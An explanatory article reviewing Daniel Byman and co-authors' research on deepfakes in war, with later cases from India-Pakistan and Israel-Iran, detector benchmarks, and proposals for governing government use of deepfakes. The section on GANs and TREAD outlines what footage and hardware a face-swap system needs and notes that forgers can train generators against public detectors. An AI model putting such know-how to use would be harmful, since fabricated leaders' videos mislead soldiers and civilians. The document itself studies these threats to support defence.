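# Daniel Byman on deepfakes, AI-enabled disinformation and international conflict

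## Who is Daniel Byman, and what does the 2023 report say deepfakes can do in a conflict?

Daniel Byman is a political scientist who studies terrorism, insurgency and intelligence. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, he runs the program that covers warfare, terrorism and irregular threats. CSIS also lists him as a professor at Georgetown University, the foreign policy editor of the national security site Lawfare and the author of nine books. According to Georgetown University's *Daniel Byman* page, he worked as a government analyst on the Middle East, then at the RAND Corporation, and between 2002 and 2004 on the staffs of the 9/11 Commission and the congressional inquiry into the same attacks. His regular partner on artificial intelligence is V.S. Subrahmanian, who heads the Northwestern Security and AI Lab (NSAIL) and who, according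 to the Buffett Institute's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Global Security*, has worked on AI and national security for more than 30 years. Subrahmanian's lab builds the software, while Byman contributes knowledge of wars, terrorist groups and intelligence services.

A deepfake is audio, video, an image or text made or altered with AI to pass as genuine. The "deep" comes from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) examines what such fakes might do in a war. The Brookings Institution published it in January 2023, when Byman was a senior fellow there. He wrote it with Subrahmanian, Subrahmanian's doctoral student Chongyang Gao, and Chris Meserole, who directed research for Brookings' initiative on AI and emerging technology. The four thought that public debate had focused on propaganda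 and elections and had missed the narrower military and intelligence uses. They also expected democracies to be tempted to use deepfakes, and proposed a review process for that case.

### The Zelenskyy video

Byman and his colleagues lead with a deepfake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in his usual olive shirt, telling Ukrainians to surrender to Russia. They call it the first high-profile use of a deepfake during an armed conflict and date it to March 2, 2022.

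That is two weeks too early. The *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), dates the incident to March 16. Hackers broke into a broadcast of the television channel Ukraine 24 that day and ran a surrender message in its news ticker. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel then shared the video file, whose metadata listed a creation time two hours before the upload. Even the two items that Byman and colleagues cite for the incident are dated March 17.

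The slip probably came from the date of an earlier warning. On March 2, Ukraine's Land Forces warned on Facebook that a fake video of Zelenskyy announcing surrender might appear, and Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022) reproduced that post with its date in *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war*. The error matters mainly because the gap between the two dates is evidence for prebunking, which means warning an audience about a likely falsehood before it appears. Byman and his co-authors recommend the practice and praise Ukraine for using it. Ukrainians had two weeks' notice of this video. If it had come out on March 2, they would have had a few hours at most.

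The fake failed. Zelenskyy posted a denial on Instagram the same day, Ukrainians mocked the picture and the sound, and Meta removed the video, although one copy on Twitter passed 120,000 views. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told Euronews that the fake was poorly made and that Ukraine had done a masterful job of warning people in advance and rebutting it. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from one case how much each mattered, since a better fake might have lasted longer despite the warning and a less prepared country might have believed this one.

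The video's origin is also less certain than the report implies. Byman and colleagues call it Russia's video, and the Buffett Institute's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2023) attributes it to Russian propagandists. DFRLab identified only hackers, the Telegram channel that passed the file on, and accounts on the Russian network VKontakte that amplified it. A fake of Vladimir Putin announcing Russia's surrender was circulating by the end of the same day.

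### GANs and TREAD

According to Byman and colleagues, people in 2023 typically made deepfake video with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One, the generator, produces fakes, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real examples. In the paper's example, someone supplies a set of real photographs of the White House. The generator starts by producing essentially random noise, which the discriminator easily marks as fake. The generator is adjusted using that result, so its next image is a little closer to the photographs. Over many rounds, the fakes improve and the discriminator separates them from real pictures less accurately. Training ends when neither network is improving.

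Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-centric generative AI models*, note that the two networks have to improve at a similar pace, and that a generator can settle into producing too narrow a range of images. The design also lets a forger use a new deepfake detector as the discriminator and retrain the generator until its fakes get past that detector.

As evidence that almost any government could do this, the report describes TREAD (Terrorism Reduction with Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes), a system from Subrahmanian's own lab that makes one person appear to say another person's words. Northwestern Engineering's *Deepfake Challenges 'Will Only Grow'* credits it to Subrahmanian and Gao. In their demonstration, Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, a dead Islamic State terrorist, appears to say in his own voice exactly what Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, says in a real video.

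The system needs 15 to 20 minutes of video of the person who supplies the words (the "trainer"), an audio recording of the target, and one good headshot of the target. NSAIL's *Terrorism Reduction with AI Deepfakes* (2022) adds that the target's audio should also run to 15 or 20 minutes, and that the trainer should sit against a white background with no noise. TREAD learns to transfer the movements of the trainer's eyes, lips and facial muscles onto the target's face. Training takes several hours but is needed only once for each pair of people. After that, the trainer can record any new message, from a few seconds to hours long, in any language they speak, and the model turns it into a video of the target delivering it. The team assembled TREAD from open-source code, and suitable hardware costs no more than about $10,000, according to the report.

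TREAD is good evidence that deepfakes were already cheap to make, but not that they deceive people, because Byman and colleagues describe no test of whether viewers believed the al-Adnani video. NSAIL left the files' metadata unchanged because the videos were only for demonstration. A real operation would have to change it, since GPS coordinates near the Pentagon would quickly expose a video of a terrorist supposedly speaking from the Sahara.

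The lab built the system because its researchers had found that Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, carries out almost no attacks during periods of internal dissension. They suggested that fake videos of its members criticising one another might cause such dissension. The correlation is weak evidence that this would reduce attacks, because something else, such as outside pressure, might cause both the dissension and the lull in attacks. Members of a small clandestine group can also often check with one another whether a quarrel is real.

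*Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (2026) describes diffusion transformers, which start from noise and remove it step by step until a video remains, as the dominant design for video generators. A footnote in the report by Byman and colleagues predicted that someone would soon adapt the text-to-image methods of 2022 to video. The change makes TREAD's requirements look heavy. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from models that learn one particular face or voice to general models that need little or no training on the target. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated clips of people speaking in public for *DF26*. The open-source models they used worked from a text prompt or a single frame and took between 3 and 33 minutes per clip on one graphics processor. Hours of preparation for each target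 are no longer much of an obstacle, although these clips are silent and five seconds long, so they are not a full substitute for a long speech in a cloned voice.

### Eight uses in a conflict

Byman and colleagues list eight purposes for which states or armed groups might use deepfakes. Most of the precedents they cite are much older than AI, going back as far as Octavian's coins and poems against Mark Antony. They claim that deepfakes will make these familiar kinds of disinformation much more powerful.

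The first use on the report's list is legitimising war and uprisings. A government that wants a war can manufacture a grievance. In 1939 SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany, which gave Germany its excuse to invade Poland. A deepfake could instead fabricate evidence that an enemy plans to attack, so that striking first looks like self-defence. It could also help an insurgency. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, whose work the report draws on heavily, imagined a fake video of an American general burning a Koran.

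Falsified orders, like those in the Zelenskyy video, exploit soldiers' habit of obedience. If soldiers believe the face and voice are their commander's, they may retreat from a position the enemy could not have taken by force.

Deepfakes can also sow confusion. Once soldiers and civilians know that an order might be fake, they may ignore a real one. The report's example is Gabon, where the president gave a stilted, expressionless address that may or may not have been a deepfake. Critics questioned whether he was fit to rule, and the military attempted a coup. He may simply have been ill, in which case doubt about a real recording was enough to feed a crisis.

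Under the same heading, the 2023 report uses Chesney and Citron's term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a dishonest person gains when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake. A politician in a real recording can now claim that AI made it. The Buffett Institute gives a Malaysian example from 2019, in which an aide vouched for a compromising video of a government minister, and the minister and his allies called it a deepfake. Whoever was right, that denial would have been much less convincing ten years earlier. Gazis and colleagues distinguish the liar's dividend, which someone exploits on purpose, from a slower, general decline in trust in recordings. The Zelenskyy fake may have added to that decline even though it fooled few people. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2022), the forensics researcher Hany Farid expected some viewers to wonder whether the president's next, genuine address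 was real.

Dividing the ranks means weakening the trust that holds an army together. A fake might show generals laughing at their own dead or privately saying the war is lost, and soldiers who believe it have less reason to fight. Fakes could also undermine popular support. Insurgents depend on civilians for food and safe passage, so fabricated footage of fighters looting the villages that shelter them could lead civilians to withhold both.

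The authors use the United States to show how deepfakes could polarise a society, since Russia had already used false content there to play up tension over Black Lives Matter protests. They imagine a video of white police officers shouting racial slurs while shooting unarmed Black men. They include polarisation in a list about war because they expect such divisions to spread into the armed forces and weaken confidence in political leaders.

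A deepfake could divide allies by showing a leader sneering at an ally's casualties. The KGB tried to divide NATO during the Cold War by circulating forged American reports that called for using nuclear weapons on members' territory, which caused widespread anger. The last use is discrediting leaders. In a possible deepfake from Myanmar, a former minister says he bribed Aung San Suu Kyi, the former leader whom the military regime regards as an enemy.

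Only three of the eight categories include a video that might actually have been a deepfake (Zelenskyy, Gabon, Myanmar), and the authors call two of those only "possible" deepfakes. The other five are illustrated with older forgeries and imagined scenarios. That is reasonable for a forecast written in early 2023, but the list only describes what somebody could try and doesn't rank which uses are likely to work. The categories also overlap. For example, a single clip of a general mocking allied casualties could divide the ranks, anger the ally and discredit the general.

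There is also some tension over who the dangerous actors are. The report opens by saying that "nearly any actor" can now make realistic fakes, but later locates the greatest danger, for now, in states with strong technical capacity, like Russia, or the money to hire it, like Saudi Arabia. Both can be true if making the video is the easy part. The people behind the Zelenskyy fake posted it online, but they also hacked a national news channel to run the surrender message there.

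### Routes to escalation

Byman and colleagues' list implies several ways a deepfake could start or worsen a war, though their report has no separate section on escalation.

One use is the fabricated pretext, which covers two different situations. In the 1939 case, the German government staged the incident itself and had already decided to invade. A deepfake used this way makes a war easier to justify but does not cause it. The more worrying possibility is that a government believes a fake video of its neighbour's invasion plans and attacks first. The report's wording covers both situations, but it gives no example of a government that clearly made that mistake.

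Another is a false order that soldiers obey. Most of the report's examples are orders to surrender or retreat, which would lose ground without necessarily widening the war. The exception is a fake order to launch chemical weapons that do not exist. Soldiers couldn't carry it out, but the enemy might see the video and retaliate or strike early.

Deepfakes can also lead soldiers to ignore genuine orders. Byman and his co-authors describe this as the mirror image of the false order, and say that troops who fear a deepfake may doubt legitimate instructions or delay following them. They do not specify which orders matter most. Ignoring a ceasefire or an instruction to hold fire seems the most dangerous, since a unit that dismisses it as a trick keeps shooting. Warnings that make soldiers less likely to obey a fake order also make them a little more likely to doubt a real one. The report suggests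 a separate means of confirming orders, such as verification codes.

A deepfake can work by any of these routes even if people believe it only briefly. In the podcast by Lostri, Byman and colleagues (2024), *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman pointed out that people might believe a deepfake for only 24, 48 or 72 hours, but that this could be the critical period. Zelenskyy's same-day denial looks fast by that standard, but a same-day denial might come too late in a crisis where leaders expect to be attacked within hours.

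The report names the dangers but does not trace how a conflict would escalate from a leader seeing a video to a leader ordering an attack, or consider what else that leader would know by then. It also does not estimate how likely any of the eight uses is. Its firmest prediction is that security and intelligence officials will "inevitably" use deepfakes, but that prediction does not cover how often the deepfakes will succeed.

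Byman and his co-authors write that "deepfakes will often fail", that even convincing ones may have limited effect, and that audiences will grow more sceptical as they learn about the technology. They cite the historian Thomas Rid, whose work shows that influence operations (organised, often covert efforts to change what a foreign audience believes or does) have a mixed record. But they also take from Rid a case in which a forgery caused trouble even after it was exposed. During the Cold War, American intelligence sent forged letters, supposedly from East Germany's trade ministry, to several of the country's trading partners, saying that economic problems prevented it from accepting further orders. The East Germans denounced the forgery at once, but because they did not know who had received it, they had to send an explanation to every customer, including those who had never seen the letter.

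## Have deepfakes since then borne the report out, and do its defences work?

In January 2023, Byman and colleagues expected deepfakes to play a growing part in international conflicts. They thought smaller states, non-state groups and even individuals would start using them as the technology became more accessible. They also expected forgers to outpace detection software in the long term, and feared that audiences who had learned to distrust recordings would doubt genuine messages too.

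Wartime use of deepfakes has grown much as Byman and his co-authors expected. Cases where a deepfake changed what an army or a government did are far harder to find.

### Three conflicts in 2025 and 2026

On May 8, 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, a video spread online that appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, regretfully confirming the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a December 2024 press conference, where the same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes. Someone had apparently dubbed the old footage with an AI-generated voice, which did not quite match his lip movements.

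News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip. The *Times of India*, the *Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* reported that Pakistan had admitted the losses, then rewrote or removed their stories. Chatterjee (2025) had exposed the fake by 1:15 the next afternoon in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, written for the fact-checking site BOOM. Alt News names several accounts that spread it but not its maker, and reports no effect on the fighting. Fakes of commanders kept appearing after the fighting. Within hours of a fatal crash at the Dubai Air Show, one showed India's air chief criticising his government's choice of jets, according to Deepfake Watch's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*.

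The clearest case of a deepfake timed to a military operation comes from the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. On June 23, between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m., Israel struck Tehran's Evin Prison, which is notorious for its treatment of political prisoners. At 12:05, an account on X posted a video that appeared to show the prison entrance exploding, one minute before the earliest authentic footage of the aftermath that the research group Citizen Lab could find on the site. Citizen Lab's investigation, *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), linked the account to a network of more than 50 fake profiles. At 12:36, the network began urging Tehran's residents to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them that the area was safe.

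Several international news outlets republished the video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working under its close supervision, most likely ran the network. They have no direct proof and infer this largely from the timing, which suggests the operators knew about the strike in advance. The network failed to bring people to the prison. Most of its appeals got very few views, although one reached 46,000. The video probably fooled journalists partly because Israel really was bombing the prison.

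Iran's fakes were cruder. According to *The First AI War*, an analysis by the Canada-based Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, the state-linked *Tehran Times* posted an AI-generated video of Tel Aviv in ruins that came from a TikTok account specialising in imagined scenes of destruction. Iranian officials and state media also claimed for weeks that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 jets, and state television showed an AI-generated picture of the wreckage, with a misplaced Star of David and undamaged grass around the crash site. State television withdrew the claim only on July 10, and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation".

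The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, brought much more of this material. Brookings examined Community Notes, which X's users write to correct one another's posts, and found that more than 5,000 had mentioned AI since the war began. Such notes made up 7 to 8% of the total for about two months in early 2026, up from 1.5% around the 2024 US election. The count is rough because the search terms included "bot" and the names of chatbots, and a user who calls a video AI-generated may be wrong. Still, a fivefold rise is hard to explain without a real increase in either AI fakes or suspicion of them.

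Governments on both sides used AI openly or covertly. The *Tehran Times* published an AI-generated satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, which got almost a million views. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* does not say how quickly investigators identified the image as AI-generated, so it is unclear whether those views came before or after. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a video on Benjamin Netanyahu's official account in which the Israeli prime minister, who doesn't speak Farsi, urged Iranians in Farsi to overthrow their government. The pictures were real, but the voice was AI-generated. His own office posted the video, so it impersonated nobody, but it could still mislead viewers about what he had recorded.

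Weaker actors have also taken up deepfakes, and many of the people posting them in 2026 wanted money. Byman and his colleagues did not discuss this motive, and all eight uses on their list serve a political or military aim. BBC Verify found AI-generated videos and satellite images of the war that had hundreds of millions of views in total, and reported that creators were earning money from such material. X, which pays some users according to how many people see their posts, said it would stop paying creators for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing that they were AI-generated. Brookings points out that enforcement relies on metadata, which people can remove, and on approved Community Notes, which are rare.

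Most of these fakes show events, such as explosions and wreckage, rather than leaders speaking. The 2023 report predicted both kinds. Its examples of faked events include troops looting or abusing civilians, and enemy soldiers raising a flag over a captured city, a fake that might persuade the defenders to flee. Nobody has documented defenders fleeing because of such a fake in any of the three conflicts.

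### Whether the fakes mattered

Some researchers think warnings about political deepfakes were exaggerated from the start. Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, found that few deepfakes in that year's elections had the impact observers feared, and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. They cite Microsoft analysts who saw many influence operations try AI and then go back to simple edits, misleading captions and fake logos. Lee (2024), in *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics*, gives an example of these simpler methods from Taiwan's election day in January 2024. A rumour of stabbings at polling stations spread with an edited photograph of a bloodied victim, which came from a Chinese state-controlled outlet.

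Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers prepared for the wrong threat. Of 389 papers on detecting a specific kind of deepfake, 71% dealt with videos of public figures. Yet Raza found no documented case of such a video deciding a 2024 election. Journalists and ordinary users, rather than detection software, exposed most of the fakes. The large harms came from fake intimate images and fraud. In 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake.

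This is good evidence that political deepfakes persuade fewer people than many expected in 2023. It is weaker evidence about war, because voters often have days to hear a correction, while a soldier who receives a false order may have minutes. Raza also sets audio aside when judging the 2024 elections, although the most plausible case of a deepfake affecting a vote is a fake recording of a Slovak candidate, released just before the 2023 election. Everyone in this debate is also counting only fakes that became public. Byman and his colleagues were especially interested in targeted intelligence operations, and a fake message sent privately to one commander might never be counted.

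The argument that simpler tricks suffice is also weaker now. When the Israel-Hamas war began in 2023, most of the misleading material was old footage passed off as new, and only a small fraction was AI-generated. Finding an old clip was easier than making a fake. By 2026 anyone could generate fake footage of a missile strike in minutes, so a deepfake no longer had to be much more persuasive than an old clip to be worth making.

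### Detectors and forgers

Byman and his colleagues were pessimistic about detection because a forger can use a new detector as a GAN's discriminator. A detector scores how likely each clip is to be fake, which is the kind of score a generator needs during training. They compared this to the way malware writers keep altering their code until security software misses it. They thought detection might eventually become impossible, or require too much computing to work quickly at scale.

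The method is most useful against detectors that anyone can download. A company that keeps its detector private and limits how often outsiders can query it gives the forger much less to train on.

In late 2022, Intel claimed 96% accuracy for its detector FakeCatcher. Other detectors have scored lower in recent tests on fakes that had circulated online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

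They measured performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher "fake" score to a randomly chosen fake than to a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For each medium, the table shows the best commercial detector and the open-source model that did best after retraining on part of the new collection.

| Medium (open-source model) | AUC on older test data | AUC on 2024 fakes | AUC after retraining | Best commercial AUC |
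|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video (GenConViT) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio (P3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images (NPR) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. The collection is harder to classify than ordinary social media content, since people tended to submit things they could not judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would reach at least 90%, but they infer this from how often their labellers agreed, and those labellers could search for original sources and consult published fact-checks.

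Later tests point the same way. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, mostly American. The best academic and government detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Paid tools generally did better. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images and again found commercial services ahead of most open-source ones. Only 21 of the images were genuine, so each one a detector misjudges raises its false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. They mention FakeCatcher but did not test it.

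These results support the forecast less strongly than they first appear to. Nobody in these tests trained a forgery model to beat the detectors. The detectors failed mainly because they had been trained on older, cleaner fakes, and retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised a simple open-source image detector's accuracy on the 2024 collection from 63% to 81% by choosing better training settings. So detectors lag behind new fakes and then partly catch up. Whether they will eventually fall behind permanently is still unknown, and a determined forger could do more damage than these tests suggest.

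Even a detector that is 96% accurate on both real and fake clips would cause trouble at scale. If it checked 10,000 clips, of which 100 were fake, it would catch 96 fakes but also flag 396 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so about four out of five flagged clips would be genuine.

### Doubt about real evidence

False claims that real images were fake became a serious problem in the Iran war. The Reuters Institute reports that a US attack on a girls' school in Minab killed more than a hundred children, and that authentic photographs of the victims and their graves circulated alongside AI-generated ones. Mahsa Alimardani of Witness told the Institute that opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified images as fake for reasons such as lighting that looked too good. Those claims spread widely before investigators confirmed that the images were real. According to Brookings, some open-source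 investigators also used supposed AI detection to dismiss authentic images, and X's chatbot Grok wrongly flagged videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed rumours about his whereabouts.

People were already calling genuine pictures fake in June 2025. Factnameh found this on the first day of the strikes on Tehran, when it looked for the usual recycled pictures and found none. Many viewers later dismissed a real video of an Israeli rocket hitting a busy street as AI-generated propaganda.

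These cases show that people make such denials, but not how many others believe them. In a 2024 paper, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. Both won the politician more support than silence or an apology did. They worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

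That is a real liar's dividend, but a narrower one than the report describes, since deepfakes were supposed to undermine trust in video. The result may no longer hold, because the participants answered before realistic video generators were in wide use, and people who have since seen many convincing fakes may find a denial easier to accept. The experiments also concern American voters and scandals, while the report's more alarming claim is that troops will hesitate over genuine orders. None of the cases from India, Pakistan, Israel or Iran shows this happening.

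Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes slow his team's investigations of possible war crimes but have not changed how it examines them. Groups that preserve footage for future trials now also have to show that nobody generated or altered it with AI.

### The recommended defences

Byman and his colleagues put most of their hope in ways of confirming that a message is real. Verification codes for military orders are probably their best idea, because they do not require anyone to judge a face or voice. They address both false orders and doubts about genuine ones. However, officers have to distribute the codes safely and accept some delay, and the codes do not help a civilian watching a supposed surrender speech on television.

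Provenance, a verifiable record of where media came from and how it has changed, could help civilians too. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches cryptographically signed information to a file, and anyone with the right software can check it. Alimardani thinks this "isn't yet a factor" in the Iran war. Most phones do not sign pictures, most AI models do not mark what they generate, and most platforms would not show the information anyway. Even with wider adoption, a missing signature would not prove a picture was fake, and Lin and colleagues worry that labelling schemes could make people too trusting of misleading content that carries no label. Armies and intelligence agencies can require their own staff to use equipment that signs files, so the recommendation suits them better than the public.

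Prebunking helped in the Zelenskyy case, alongside other factors. It works best when people can guess what the fake will be, and a surrender speech by a president under invasion is fairly easy to guess. Nobody could have similarly warned the public about the Evin video, which appeared during the strikes it claimed to show.

The report also recommends greater digital literacy. In their *Wall Street Journal* essay *The Deepfake Dangers Ahead*, Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian (2023) added that free societies should prioritise open discourse and respect citizens' discernment. But it matters what people are taught. The accounts that rejected the Minab photographs were looking closely at the lighting, as advice on spotting fakes encourages people to do. Alt News, by contrast, got the right answer about the Pakistani general by finding the original press conference. Teaching people to look for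 a picture's source therefore seems safer than teaching them to look for flaws, although most people scrolling through a feed will do neither.

Byman and his colleagues suggest that journalists copy intelligence analysts, who state how confident they are in a judgment. Alexios Mantzarlis, a veteran fact-checker, similarly told the Reuters Institute that journalists should publish what is known and unknown before verification is complete. A headline calling the Chaudhry video unverified would have saved several Indian newsrooms a retraction. Byman and his colleagues recognise that this is difficult because less careful people fill the gap while careful ones work slowly.

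None of these measures removes fakes from circulation, and platforms have become slower to remove them. Brookings found that a falling share of Community Notes gets enough votes to appear publicly, and the number of volunteers does not necessarily rise when a war starts. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's report on the India-Pakistan fighting, examined 437 posts on X and found that only 73 carried a note.

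### Disinformation against companies

Byman (2025) later took up a related problem outside war. His March CSIS brief, *Foreign Malign Influence Targeting U.S. and Allied Corporations*, draws on off-the-record interviews with corporate security staff and disinformation experts. He argues that Russia attacks American companies mainly to discredit the United States and punish supporters of Ukraine, while China more often wants a commercial advantage. Russia spreads many different stories and amplifies those that catch on, whereas China prefers to have its accounts repeat one consistent message.

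Little of his evidence involves AI. The main example that does is a set of fake images, circulated by Russian media accounts, of Disney World under water after Hurricane Milton in October 2024. Byman expects deepfakes to make the problem worse, and quotes a 2018 warning that a fake video of a chief executive could disrupt a merger even if it was later exposed. But the most concrete damage he describes came from simpler methods. A forged Pentagon memo of unknown origin caused a sharp fall in Broadcom's share price, and false claims about 5G, which Russian outlets had promoted, led to arson attacks on telecommunications equipment in Britain and the Netherlands. One company official said that foreign accounts had kept minor but real product faults in the news for weeks instead of the usual day or two.

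The interviews are useful because companies rarely discuss this publicly, but it is hard to judge the size of the problem from them. An official who believes a campaign lost the company several sales cannot easily rule out other reasons. Byman thinks his sources greatly underestimate the amount of disinformation, since many firms struggle to track it.

He advises companies to share information with each other and to practise "pre-bunking", by which he means alerting journalists and influencers early in a campaign. That is later than the warning Ukraine gave, but more realistic for a company that cannot predict which rumour is coming. He also suggests building a network of social media advocates before a crisis, through a public relations firm if necessary, and says the more independent the advocates are, the better. Companies would need to disclose any such relationship, because a hidden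 network of friendly accounts would look a lot like the campaigns it was meant to counter.

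## Should a democracy ever use deepfakes, and who should decide?

In 2023, Byman and three colleagues argued that democracies should usually resist the temptation to copy an opponent's methods. Democracies depend on informed voters, and in wartime a government needs its people to believe what it tells them. One botched fake could discredit its statements on hundreds of other matters. They advise against deepfake propaganda even when an adversary is already using it, since a public used to fairly reliable information has more to lose. They also rule out three of the eight uses they list: dividing allies, undermining popular support and polarising societies.

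They stop short of a complete ban because they expect officials to use deepfakes anyway when the stakes seem high enough. They compare this to the search for Osama bin Laden. The United States reportedly exploited a house-by-house vaccination programme, which they describe as one against polio, to confirm that he lived in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. This put trust in future health campaigns at risk, and they say the damage did follow. They reason that a government willing to risk that harm to find one man might also accept the risks of a deepfake. The analogy is good evidence that officials will be tempted. It is also a reason not to leave the choice to the agency running the operation, since the Pakistani families who were harmed had no say.

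Byman and his co-authors can also imagine better uses, such as a deepfake of a Russian general ordering troops away from a besieged Ukrainian city so that aid could get in. They therefore suggest two kinds of rules.

One is an international agreement or code of conduct, perhaps under the United Nations. They admit that states already using deepfakes might be unenthusiastic, but think even those states may want limits on fakes that could disrupt industry or health care. Their precedent, which they call flawed, is the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that helps governments exchange information in investigations. It is a weak precedent because governments that signed it agreed to help one another catch criminals, while under a deepfake code they would be agreeing to restrain their own intelligence services, whose work is secret and hard to check.

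### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The other suggestion is a review inside each government, modeled on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The US uses the VEP to decide whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it secret for use against adversaries. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision. In *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) explain the VEP with an invented example.

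Suppose someone at the FBI discovers a flaw in Microsoft Word. If the flaw is new and not publicly known, it qualifies for review, and the FBI reports it to the VEP's secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) typically manages. The secretariat has one business day to tell its contacts at ten agencies, any of which can claim an interest in exploiting the flaw. If the agencies disagree, their representatives on an Equities Review Board try to reach a consensus. If they can't, they take a majority vote, and any agency on the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council (NSC) at the White House.

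In the example, NSA specialists want to use the flaw to break into an Iranian drone facility. But the Pentagon also uses Word, and if the Iranians noticed the intrusion, they could learn about the flaw and use it against the Pentagon. The board might therefore tell Microsoft, which would fix the flaw. The board might choose differently if the target were the internal networks of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and intelligence indicated an imminent attack.

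The analogy is weak in several places, most of which Byman and his co-authors point out. A flaw in Word exists whatever the board decides, but somebody has to make a deepfake. Microsoft wants to hear about flaws in its software, whereas a social media company would host the deception without knowing it. Retaliation is also easier, because anyone with a consumer app can answer a deepfake with another. And a deepfake can mislead the government's own citizens, or make them distrust the government once they learn of it.

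Restraint is also likely to have weaker advocates in a deepfakes review than in the VEP, unless somebody has the specific job of defending it. Officials who argue for restraint in the VEP can point to a concrete benefit, because disclosing a software flaw protects everyone who uses the program. Officials who argue against a deepfake can only point to a loss of trust that might come years later or never.

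### Five scenarios and six experts

In March 2024, Byman, Daniel Linna and Subrahmanian turned the idea into a more detailed procedure in *Government Use of Deepfakes*. Linna teaches law and technology at Northwestern. The three wrote five scenarios and discussed them with six experts: a retired American general, a retired head of a US intelligence agency, a retired general from Asia, a former White House and NSC lawyer, a technology executive, and a disinformation specialist at a European think tank.

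| Scenario | Proposed deepfake | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen election | A hostile ruler takes a payoff and orders ballot-stuffing | The authors warn that he could deny it and stir up a nationalist backlash |
| Genocide | A leader planning mass murder boasts of theft and insults his own supporters | Possibly acceptable as a last resort, though true evidence might work better |
| Invasion | A leader about to invade boasts that he fools his people with fake videos | Mixed |
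| Stock market crash | A company's known critic reassures investors after a criminal hoax | All six opposed governments helping a private company this way |
| Stolen designs | A drug company plants flawed designs for thieves to take | All but one were enthusiastic |

The experts interviewed were most supportive of planting fake designs for thieves to steal. Even in a version where thieves build a missile from a fake design and it explodes, killing six people, all but one of the experts blamed the thieves. But in Lostri and colleagues' podcast, Subrahmanian agreed that a company could plant such files without asking the government. The experts therefore came closest to consensus on a case that the proposed review would not normally handle.

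Some of the experts were also comfortable with a fake image of a real event, such as a burial pit that nobody could safely photograph. Byman compared this to good fiction, which can make a war more vivid, but he saw a "huge danger" that such images would discredit genuine pictures taken by people who had risked their lives. He preferred to label them as artificial, which would mean they were no longer deepfakes in the sense of passing as genuine.

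### Seven questions about an invasion

The three authors used the interviews to draw up seven questions for officials to answer before using a deepfake, covering its efficacy, audience, harms, legality, target, goal and traceability. The invasion scenario is a good test because it resembles Ukraine in early 2022. In it, Country R is massing troops against a small neighbour and preparing fake videos in which the neighbour's soldiers fire first. A Western government learns of this and considers releasing its own fake, in which R's leader brags about making such videos and about how easily his people believe them.

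This probably would not work. The leader would immediately and truthfully deny it. The Western government would also do better to publish its genuine intelligence that R is preparing fakes. The former White House lawyer recommended this approach for Russian deepfakes inside the United States: getting ahead of the story, rebutting it, and using cyber operations to stop the fakes from spreading.

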